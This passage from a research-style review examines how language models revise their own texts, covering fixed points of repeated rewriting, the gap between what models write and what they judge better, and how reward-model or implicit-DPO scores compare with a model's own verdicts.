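| 2020, temperature 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.67 | 80% |

The model sometimes resumed editing abstracts that it had returned unchanged. At the default temperature, GPT-5.5 returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged at some point, but only 28 in the last round, so it must have resumed editing at least 19. The same thing happened to 4 of the 50 at temperature 0, although a perfectly deterministic model would never resume editing a text it had returned unchanged. Rounding differences on busy servers could explain those cases.

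To describe how the edits shrank, the researchers fitted a curve to the average edit distance between version *t* and version *t* + 1:

$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c, \qquad A = 0.0585,\; k = 0.923,\; c = 0.0070$$

At the default temperature, the first edit has a fitted size of about 6.6% of the text (*A* + *c*). The part above the floor (*c* = 0.7%) then shrinks by about 60% each round, so the fourth edit is about 1.1%. The floor is roughly ten characters in a 1,500-character abstract.

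The curve fits the averages closely, but individual abstracts may not have settled gradually. The average would fall in much the same way if every abstract received edits of the same size until it stopped changing, with a 60% chance of stopping each round. The small edits that remain could also include cycles, such as GPT-5.5 repeatedly adding and removing the same hyphen. Comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier would reveal such cycles.

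Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash judge ten of the temperature-0 chains. In all ten, it preferred the final version to both the original and the first revision (95% interval 72% to 100%). Because Gemini was the judge, the study doesn't test whether the revisions GPT-5.5 made agree with GPT-5.5's own preferences.

Gemini's scores are also a little puzzling, because its average for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after the first revision, which made the largest changes, and then to 5.0 after nine much smaller revisions. Repeating the comparison with the versions shuffled and unlabelled would show whether the scores depended on the text or on its place in the sequence.

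### What makes a text settle instead of alternate?

The polishing and abstract experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Polished paragraphs | Revised abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Prompt | A bare request to polish | Eight rules, including to keep optimal sentences unchanged |
| Decoding | Likeliest of ten candidates at temperature 0.6 | One output at temperature 0 or the default |
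| Reported result | Return toward the version two rounds earlier | Little or no change after a few rounds |

Decoding probably isn't the main cause. When Geng and colleagues always took the most likely token, the sentences they tested went into cycles and the abstracts reached fixed points. Temperature mattered more for how much the text kept fluctuating.

The prompt is a more plausible explanation, because GPT-5.5's instructions discouraged the unnecessary synonyms that make up many paraphrase cycles. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated rewriting can converge or keep producing new variations, depending on the prompt.

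In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 revise 230 pieces of Java code five times to make them more readable. The model usually made large changes first and then settled, but prompts that focused on naming sometimes led it to switch back and forth between names.

The bug-fixing models were allowed to leave a text alone and still produced cycles, so permission isn't enough to prevent them. The model matters too. In Stroganov's experiment, the Claude models always stopped rewriting their system prompts, while GPT-4o almost never did. Giving GPT-5.5 the bare polishing prompt and GPT-4o-mini the eight rules would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

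An instruction can change how much revisions change the text without changing the preference between wordings. Suppose a sentence has two possible wordings, A and B, and each round of revision changes A to B with probability *a* and B to A with probability *b*. Over many rounds, the sentence uses wording B a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time.

| Chance of changing A to B | Chance of changing B to A | Share of rounds with B | What an observer sees |
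|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 90% | The text rarely changes |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | Mostly B, with brief returns to A |
| 98% | 98% | 50% | Constant alternation |

The first two rows show the same lean toward B, one under a cautious prompt and the other under an eager one. A model with that lean may still occasionally return to A, because sampling sometimes produces the less favoured edit. In the last row, the pressure to change something hides any preference. A tester can estimate *a* and *b* by asking for one revision of A in many fresh conversations and one revision of B in many others. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of a preference than a single long chain.

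### Gains that fade or reverse

A text can also keep moving in one direction without getting better overall. In Dewri's *GIER* (2025), GPT-4.1 went through five rounds of scoring its own answer against descriptions of possible flaws, explaining the scores and revising the answer. Unlike the models in the paraphrasing tests, it could see its earlier attempts. The table shows results for 100 examples per task, measured against reference answers.

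| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found for scientific claims | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Relevant privacy-policy sentences found | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Selected privacy-policy sentences that were relevant | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Human reasoning steps matched | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

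Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and the later changes were generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the privacy task, GPT-4.1 kept selecting more sentences, so it found more of the relevant ones but also included more irrelevant ones. Whether the last answer is better than the first depends on how much a reader minds the extra material. These results don't directly measure which answer GPT-4.1 would have picked.

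Vaguer requests can produce a similar drift. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn chains with four models and found that requests such as "improve it" often stopped helping or reduced correctness after the first few turns. When Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly tried to make an idea more novel, the text grew steadily longer. The last version was over 16 times as long as the first, yet fewer than 9% of its short phrases were new. More specific requests sometimes worked much later in the chain, particularly those to elaborate on each step of a mathematical solution.

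### What a fixed point leaves open

When revision reaches a fixed point, the model has stopped changing the text, but it may not rank that text highest. It may be unable to find an improvement in one step, or copying may be the most likely continuation when the text is in its context.

A model can stop changing its text even when it still reports a problem. In one of the bug-fixing examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported that a command was in the wrong place, but its replacement code was identical to the original. Wang-Lin and colleagues count such cases as fixed points, separately from those where the model reports no bugs.

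A researcher could test whether GPT-5.5 prefers its fixed points by asking it to compare each final abstract with the original and every intermediate version. The researcher would need to repeat each comparison several times, in fresh conversations and with the abstracts in both orders. If the revisions follow a ranking, the final version should win or tie every time.

Even that would show only that the final version is the best in its own chain. The researcher should also start from several drafts of the same abstract and let GPT-5.5 revise each until it stops. If the chains end at different texts and GPT-5.5 consistently prefers one of them, it stopped revising the others before reaching a version it ranks higher.

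## Why might a model revise one way and judge another?

A model can rank one version of a paragraph above another and still never write the better one, because revising and judging are different tasks. When a model revises, it samples a whole new text, given the original task, the draft and an instruction. When it judges, it samples a short label, given the task and two finished texts:

$$\text{revision} \sim p(\text{text} \mid \text{task, draft, “improve this”})$$

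$$\text{verdict} \sim p(\text{label} \mid \text{task, A, B, “which is better?”})$$

The same network computes the probabilities of a model's edits and of its verdicts, so the two are probably related, but they don't have to agree. Let *a* again be the chance that the model changes wording A to wording B, and *b* the chance of the reverse. Its edits and verdicts follow the same ranking only if *a* is larger than *b* whenever the model usually picks B over A, and smaller whenever it usually picks A.

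Ordinary training does not require a model's revisions to agree with its preferences. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text, and later stages reward good responses to individual prompts. A model can get better at both writing and judging without any step that compares the two. If both skills track quality, its revisions and preferences should agree when one version is much better than the other, but they can easily disagree when the two versions are about equally good.

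### The generator-evaluator gap

What a model produces can differ from what it endorses, a difference researchers call the generator-evaluator or generator-validator gap. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues proposed an influential measure of it in 2023. A model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was correct, and each case counted as a match or a mismatch. To narrow the gap, they trained models further on the cases that matched.

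Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) object in *RankAlign* that this measure covers only the answers a model is confident enough to produce. A judge also has to assess texts the model would rarely write. They give two examples from the small model Gemma-2-2B. It agrees that a poodle is a mammal, but is fairly unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It is most likely to continue a similar sentence about olives with "fruit", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

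Their own measure gives every candidate answer two scores:

$$l_G = \log \frac{p(\text{answer})}{1 - p(\text{answer})}, \qquad l_V = \log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

The score *l*<sub>G</sub> measures how likely the model is to give the answer, based on the answer's first token. The score *l*<sub>V</sub> measures how strongly the model endorses the answer when asked whether it is correct. The gap is small if the two scores are highly correlated across all questions and answers.

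A high overall correlation can be misleading, because a model that is good at both tasks will score correct answers high and incorrect ones low in each. When Gemma-2-2B named the category a thing belongs to, the correlation was 0.76 over all answers, but only 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. The correlations within each group are more relevant to revision, because the draft and the revision are often both acceptable.

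RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two question-answer pairs and treats the one whose answer the model is more likely to produce as the winner. The penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{winner}) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{loser})]\big)$$

where β controls how sharply the penalty responds to the difference. This has the same form as the penalty for training a reward model, except that the model's own writing probabilities decide the winner. The training therefore pushes the model's judgments toward the order in which it would produce the answers.

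The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. The correlations cover correct answers only. Writing accuracy is based on whether an answer's first token is among the model's 100 most likely tokens, as it should be for a correct answer.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Writing accuracy before | Writing accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.55 | 0.88 | 84% | 84% |
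| Replacing a word in a sentence | 0.33 | 0.68 | 78% | 51% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 99% | 95% |
| Answering trivia questions | 0.19 | 0.57 | 89% | 45% |

Training made the two scores agree much more, but on two of the tasks the model became far worse at producing correct answers. The benefit also didn't always carry over to other tasks. Training Gemma-2-2B on categories raised the overall correlation for word replacement by 0.13, but training it on last words lowered that correlation by 0.27. A model seems able to learn agreement between writing and judging for one kind of task and lose it for another.

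### Familiar wording and good wording

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that a model's raw scores for writing and judging shouldn't match. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to a medical question. A good model should accept both when judging, but will use the familiar term more often when writing.

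Consistency can be defined for an idealised agent that has beliefs about which answers are correct. If the agent is certain, it is consistent when it endorses exactly the answers it believes correct and produces no others. If it is uncertain, it assigns probabilities to many possible sets of correct answers, and its endorsement of an answer, *v*, is the total probability of the sets that include it.

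Let *g* be the probability that the agent gives a particular answer when someone asks for a correct one, and *h* the probability that it gives the same answer when someone asks for an incorrect one. Then

$$g = v\,c, \qquad h = (1-v)\,w$$

where *c* is the average chance of choosing the answer when the agent believes it correct, and *w* is the average chance of choosing it as an incorrect answer when the agent believes it incorrect. Dividing one equation by the other gives

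$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{g}{h} \cdot \frac{w}{c}$$

If familiarity affects both kinds of request equally, *w* equals *c* and the last factor disappears. The ratio *g*/*h* then matches the odds the agent gives to the answer being correct.

For example, suppose an agent is 95% sure that helium is a noble gas and 95% sure that xenon is one. When asked for a noble gas, it names helium 60% of the time and xenon 2% of the time, in each case if it believes that gas qualifies. Then *g* is 57% for helium and 1.9% for xenon, which makes helium look thirty times as good. But *h* is 3% for helium and 0.1% for xenon, so *g*/*h* is 19 for both, which matches the agent's 95-to-5 odds that each is a noble gas.

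Real models aren't ideal agents, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't check whether *w* equals *c*. But correcting for familiarity sometimes reduced the measured gap without any training. When Gemma-2-9B scored responses to instructions with checkable rules, the correlation between writing and judging rose from 0.16 to 0.44 after the researchers divided out each text's probability without a prompt. When Gemma-4-31B scored Python code, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while a correction based on requests for incorrect code raised it slightly, to 0.39. Familiarity therefore explains part of the gap in some tasks, but these corrections don't reliably remove it across tasks.

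The training method FLORA pushes the model's writing probabilities toward its judgments, the opposite direction from RankAlign. It also applies the familiarity correction, compares only responses to the same prompt, and uses some correctness labels. On Python code, the correlation for Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.22 before training to 0.76, while the best earlier method reached 0.49. The chance that a correct program scored above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, and the model's accuracy as a judge did not fall. Training without the familiarity correction lowered the correlation by 0.16 on code but by less than 0.02 on the other two tasks, so most of the gain on those tasks must come from the rest of the method.

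The tests used fixed sets of responses, many of them written by other models. They show that training can make the probabilities a model assigns to responses agree better with its judgments of them, but not that the model then writes better answers or revises its text toward versions it prefers.

The argument about familiarity does suggest a way for edits and verdicts to conflict. Let *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> be how readily a model writes two wordings for reasons unrelated to quality, and let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be their scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. In a simple model where both familiarity and quality make a wording more likely to appear in a rewrite, the edit rates satisfy

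$$\log \frac{a}{b} = (r_B - r_A) + (\log f_B - \log f_A)$$

Suppose the model prefers "closed" to "shut down" in 73% of comparisons, a score difference of 1, but would be ten times as likely to write "shut down" if quality had no influence. It will then change "closed" to "shut down" about 3.7 times as often as it makes the reverse change. Most of its edits between the two will go against its preference, even though quality influences both its edits and its preferences.

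### Consistency within a model and skill across models

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models recognised properties they had just tried to give their own outputs. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve it. In other tests, it wrote either an example of a concept or a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then judged whether the output fitted the description. The 3,951 test cases covered 491 concepts, from medical diagnoses to rules of probability.

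Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, the researchers adjusted the agreement rate:

$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A model that agrees with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test scores 0.6. Averaged over models, the score was 0.89 for recognising a valid example and 0.58 for recognising a right answer with a wrong reason. For a right answer with incomplete reasoning it was −0.08, about what guessing would produce.

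The low score for incomplete reasoning could matter for self-revision, because a common reason to revise is that something is missing. But a mismatch doesn't show which step failed. The model may have overlooked the missing reasoning, or it may have written complete reasoning despite the instruction and then judged it correctly. A high score is also ambiguous when the consistent answer is "yes", because a model that approves everything would score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they have not fully separated consistency from this tendency to agree.

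The researchers then compared the scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that were more consistent repeated more of the mistakes, even after accounting for medical knowledge. An increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. But within individual models, being more consistent about one medical concept than another didn't help predict where the model would make mistakes.

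The study shows that consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a model can make an error and then approve it. But the study covers only ten models, and a difference in how developers trained them could explain both results. It therefore does not show that making a particular model more consistent would make it less safe.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared models' writing skill with their judging skill in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to those of a fixed opponent, and again by how well their verdicts on pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's. The rank correlation was 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set.

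The models that wrote best were therefore usually the best judges too. This is consistent with the gap found within individual models, because the two rankings only compare models with one another. The rankings could be identical even if every model rejected 30% of its own revisions.

The correlations also depend on the choice of GPT-4o as the standard for both good writing and good judging. A model with similar preferences to GPT-4o's would rise in both rankings. The researchers removed comparisons where GPT-4o's choice changed when the two texts swapped order, which were 51% of the technical set and 58% of the open-ended set. Without this filter, the correlations were much lower. A draft and its revision probably resemble the removed pairs more than the clear ones that remained.

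### Can a model choose the best of its own answers?

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that judging is easier than writing by having a model write four answers to each question and then pick the best. They compared the average score of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random:

$$D = S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}}$$

A positive *D* means the model's choices are better than chance. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, truthful answers and general instructions, and the models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4-turbo. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better than the random ones. Changing the prompt made little difference.

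The design limits how large *D* can be, because a choice matters only when the four answers differ in quality. Suppose all four are equally good for 80% of the questions, and on the rest the model picks a correct answer 70% of the time, while a random pick would be correct 50% of the time. The overall gain would be only 4 percentage points, even though the model beats chance by 20 points on the questions where its choice matters. The researchers sampled answers at a moderate temperature, so many sets may have contained near-duplicates.

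The strongest models they tested, including GPT-4-turbo, had small positive values of *D* on nearly all the tasks. These models are now old. Liu and colleagues note that Song and colleagues later found checking easier than writing for some tasks. The 2026 FLORA study deliberately used tasks on which models judged better than they wrote. The claim that models can't select among their own answers is therefore too broad, but it is a reasonable warning about a model's choice between two similar texts.

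A model that chooses between texts better than chance may still make edits that don't match its choices. It might reliably recognise the clearer of two paragraphs but be unable to write a clearer one. It would then often correctly prefer the original to its own revision.

### Instructions that invite disagreement

The explanations so far apply to writing in general, but others are specific to showing a model a draft and telling it to reconsider. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test of how much the instruction itself matters.

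Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, read film reviews and estimated each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. They then saw their earlier ratings with short explanations and could keep or change the ratings. All five became less accurate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06.

The prompt encouraged the models to change ratings by attributing the earlier rating to "another annotator", asking them to agree or disagree, and adding that agreement was not required. When the researchers told the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy. They still lost some, so the prompt's wording explained only part of the loss.

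This is direct evidence that asking a model to reconsider can lead to harmful changes, although it comes from ratings, not prose. It is consistent with Stroganov's finding that models were less likely to stop rewriting their system prompts when told to improve.

### Errors that survive a rewrite

A draft that the model has rejected can also influence its revision. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model solved the problems once from scratch and once after seeing an incorrect solution, with instructions to check that solution before writing a new one. The table shows accuracy on 132 difficult science questions.

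| Model | No draft | One incorrect draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58% | 34% |
| Nemotron-32B | 67% | 49% |

The strongest models were more resistant. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

To test whether the models were reusing parts of the draft, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could measure the distance between two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Solutions written after an incorrect draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. The new attempts kept some of the draft's structure, so the models weren't just distracted by the extra text.

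Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't prevent this. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly labelled the draft incorrect, it solved only 34% of the 2025 competition problems, compared with 59% from scratch. The 34% excludes runs where the model misjudged the draft, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. In similar runs, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than from scratch.

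In these runs, GPT-OSS-20B can reject a solution and then write another that shares its structure, which suggests that judging a draft and avoiding its influence are separate abilities. This is similar to a conflict between a model's revisions and its pairwise preferences, but the model judged one solution at a time and did not compare the draft with its own rewrite.

In the main experiment, the incorrect solutions for each task came from three of the stronger open models. Most models were therefore working from another model's draft, so the results don't isolate self-revision. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, and its accuracy gradually fell, but taking the most common answer from many independent attempts improved accuracy.

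Training only partly solved the problem. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which it rejected an incorrect draft and then started again without referring to it. Accuracy after an incorrect draft rose from 18% to 41% on one year's competition problems, but only from 19% to 21% on the next year's. The model solved about 52% of both sets from scratch. Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

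When a paragraph has no single right answer, this kind of influence might produce revisions the model can't tell apart from the draft more often than revisions it judges worse. A rewrite that keeps the draft's structure and most of its faults may be hard to distinguish from it. This is a prediction, since Cheng and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers.

### Revision as a fresh attempt

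Tao and colleagues argue that models often produce a second attempt instead of finding and fixing a fault. They tested this with multiple-choice questions that asked which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics problem. Each model then answered again, once after seeing its first answer and once without seeing it. Over ten runs, four of the five models were about equally accurate both ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly less accurate after seeing its first answer, at 81% instead of 83%.

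Newer models showed a similar pattern. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% when GPT-5.2 reconsidered its answers, and from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini.

The models changed incorrect answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models could detect some of their errors, but a model can produce the same pattern by answering each question again without examining its first answer. If it had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, it would change at least 80% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, a ratio of at least four.

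In a further test, each model was told whether its first answer was right. A model told that it was wrong could rule out that answer and guess among the other three, which would succeed a third of the time.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after being told |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 33% |
| Mistral Large | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17% |

Most of the models did not reliably fix known errors. The questions a model gets wrong are the hardest ones for it, so a correction rate below 33% may reflect a strong mistaken belief rather than an inability to revise.

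Tao and colleagues argue that revising cannot reduce uncertainty without outside evidence about the correct answer. The first answer contains no such evidence because it comes from the model and the question.

This argument overstates the limits of revision. A draft that contains no new evidence may still help a model use what it already knows, just as writing out intermediate steps helps a person solve a long calculation. Human annotators in the same study improved even though nobody told them which answers were wrong. The experiments support only the narrower claim that these models gained little from rereading their own short answers.

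The idea that revision is just a fresh attempt makes a clear prediction about pairwise verdicts. If the draft and the revision are two independent samples from the same prompt, neither has an advantage, whatever the judge's tastes. On average, the revision should win exactly half of the decided pairs:

$$\frac{W}{W+L} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

The later edits in Stroganov's test won 9 of 20 decided pairs. This fits the prediction, but a result from so few pairs would also fit many others. *Refine-n-Judge* reports a reliable preference for first refinements, which doesn't fit the prediction, at least for weak drafts. A tester can check the prediction directly by asking the model for an unrelated second draft and comparing how often that draft and the revision each beat the first draft.

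Revised answers may also be more typical of the model. Tao and colleagues measured how similar the explanations accompanying the first and second answers were to the average of several fresh attempts. In all five models, the second explanation was closer. The human annotators' revisions moved slightly the other way. If this also happens with prose, a model revising its own text could replace an unusual but effective opening sentence with a more ordinary one, yet still prefer the original when comparing the two.

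### Rewriting freely and choosing from a list

The format of an answer also affects how readily a model changes it. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (November 2025), Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues had six models respond to the same questions both by writing their own answers and by choosing from a list. The questions tested common misconceptions or asked what an ambiguous pronoun referred to. The models then reviewed their answers for up to five rounds.

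Models often changed their free-form answers. Early changes fixed some mistakes, but later changes increasingly introduced new mistakes. Models that chose from a list rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong.

Revising text is like free writing and judging a pair is like choosing from a list, so a model might readily rewrite a paragraph yet consistently prefer the original. But the stability in this experiment came from models that could see their earlier choices, whereas a careful tester collects each verdict in a fresh conversation. The lists also included the right answer, so the models had less to discover. Most of the models were small, and the largest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is an older one. The results show that the format matters, but they only suggest that it causes edits and verdicts to conflict.

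### Do preferences guide what a model writes?

Even a stable preference may have little influence on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two government policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 0.944, so the choices were highly regular.

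The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each task had two versions of the prompt, one offering an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models compared the texts without seeing the prompts.

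| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is compatible with no effect. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the panel could tell the difference. Directly asking for effort improved the text in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome improved it in none.

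This experiment did not involve revision, and the preferences it measured concerned events in the world. A model could ignore a promised reward and still edit toward the paragraph it prefers, because improving the text is the task. More relevantly, explicit instructions had a large effect on the writing, while the fitted preferences had no measurable effect. This makes it more plausible that the wording of a revision prompt could outweigh the model's preference between two versions.

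Studies of stated and revealed preferences have found larger mismatches, but their size depends on the questions. Gu and colleagues measured how much a model's probability of following a principle changed between a general question and a specific scenario. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a model can answer the two differently without contradicting itself. For example, one general question asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario asked a fictional person with a good income to choose between two particular partners.

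The answer options in a test also affect the result. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from its general statements and once from its choices in specific dilemmas. When the models always had to pick a side, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the general questions allowed neutral answers and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Many of the forced answers probably reflected weak preferences or none.

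Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, because many models then chose a side so rarely that the correlation fell to zero or below. The same models can look fairly consistent or completely inconsistent, depending on where they are allowed to be neutral. Putting a model's own ranking of values into its system prompt often made its choices in the dilemmas match the ranking less well.

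Letting the model leave the draft unchanged or call the two texts equal could shift the agreement rate for revisions in the same way, even if the model did not change.

### How to tell the causes apart

None of these experiments compared a model's free-text revision with the same model's pairwise preference between the draft and the revision. Some tested revision but scored it against correct answers, and others tested writing and judging without any revision. Applying any of them to the agreement rate therefore requires some extrapolation.

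| Possible cause | Evidence from revision | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and judging follow different rankings | None; the tests used fixed answers | Revise A and B many times in fresh conversations and compare the edit rates with the verdicts |
| Familiar wording appears too readily | None; the tests used fixed answers | Check whether losing revisions use wording that is common in the model's first drafts |
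| The instruction invites changes | Film ratings | Compare a neutral prompt with one that asks for a change |
| The draft's errors carry over | Problems with checkable answers, mostly using other models' drafts | Describe the fault and ask for a new text without showing the draft |
| The revision is only a fresh attempt | Multiple-choice answers | Compare the revision's win rate with that of an unrelated second draft |
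| Free writing is less stable than choosing | Short answers, with earlier attempts visible | Offer the finished revision and ask whether to keep the draft or switch |

These causes can also act together. A prompt that requires a change may lead a model to alter a sentence that was already good, and the model may then choose the new wording because it is familiar. In that case, a neutral prompt would lead to fewer edits that contradict the model's judgements, but the remaining edits could still favour familiar wording.

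## What does it show when a reward model disagrees about a revision?

A model's revision can conflict with its stated preference, as in the bridge example, where the model rewrote a paragraph and then preferred the original. A tester could have a reward model score both versions, but the score alone wouldn't settle which is better. How much it should count depends on how accurate the reward model is, which qualities it rewards, and whether it shares the writing model's biases.

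### Three ways to score the same pair

Three ways to compare the texts are the writing model's own verdict, a reward model's score, and the *implicit reward*, which is calculated from the writing model's probabilities without prompting it for a verdict.

The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the writing model directly on pairs with a known winner, without a separate reward model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give the implicit reward of a text *y* for a prompt *x* as

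$$\text{implicit reward} = \beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + C(x)$$

Here *p*<sub>trained</sub> is the probability that the trained model gives the text, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a reference model gives it. The reference model is usually a copy from before training. The constant β is 0.1 in their experiments. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a tester compares two texts written for the same prompt.

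In this invented example, training has made both versions of the bridge paragraph more likely. The probabilities are given as natural logarithms, and the rewards omit the term that cancels when the two versions are compared.

| Text | Log probability before training | Log probability after training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | −210 | −200 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Revision | −218 | −203 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |

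The difference in implicit reward is 0.5, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 62% preference for the revision. But the trained model is about 20 times as likely to write the draft as the revision (e<sup>3</sup> ≈ 20). The implicit reward measures how training changed a text's probability, so it partly removes the effect of familiar wording, which was already likely before training.

The result depends on the choice of reference model. Zhou and colleagues note that the preference can reverse when the same trained model is compared with its version from the previous training round instead of its original base model. The tester should also compute both probabilities from the original writing task alone. If the prompt includes the draft, the model can copy from it, and the score no longer measures how well each text answers the task.

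When a comparison uses reward scores, the tester can't identify indistinguishable pairs by swapping the order of the texts, and so has to decide which score differences are too small to count. For example, the tester could treat any difference below 0.2 as a tie, since it corresponds to a preference of less than 55% for the higher-scoring text.

### Disagreement inside one model

Zhou and colleagues compared a model's own judgments with its implicit rewards in a self-rewarding setup. Mistral-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained with DPO on pairs in which it had scored one answer higher. The new version then repeated the process. The table shows how often the model's judgments and implicit rewards favoured different answers.

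| Training round | Pairs from the previous round | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two scorers whose judgments were unrelated would also disagree on about half of all pairs. The pairs tested were separate answers to the same prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about drafts and revisions.

The disagreement on pairs from the previous round is especially informative. Training had just pushed the implicit reward to match the previous version's judgments of those pairs, so a mismatch mostly means that the new version contradicted the judgments it was trained on.

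The researchers suggest that the new version may have become a better judge, or may not have improved at judging as expected. The second explanation fits better, because on a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, Mistral-7B's judgments were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

A judge that guesses will disagree with any other scorer about half the time. If one scorer is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then

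$$P(\text{disagree}) = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

When *a* is 50%, the result is 50% for any *b*. The near-chance disagreement is therefore probably due more to a small model's weak judgment than to a conflict between two firm preferences.

The same formula helps interpret a dispute with an external reward model:

| Accuracy of own verdict | Accuracy of reward model | They disagree | Reward model is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
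|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 50% | 94% |
| 60% | 90% | 42% | 86% | 93% |

Two fairly good scorers will disagree on almost a third of pairs, and if they are equally accurate, the disagreement gives no reason to trust one over the other. Their agreement is more informative, but only if they make different mistakes. If both score longer texts higher, they can both rate a longer but worse revision above the original.

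### What training for consistency changed

Zhou and colleagues then trained the model's two internal scorers to agree. When one scorer was at least 70% confident about a pair, a penalty pushed the other toward the same answer. They trained the model's writing only on pairs where both scorers agreed.

The results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A GPT-4 model picks the better answer in each pair, and the reported win rate is adjusted for length.

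| Source of the training preferences | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgments | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
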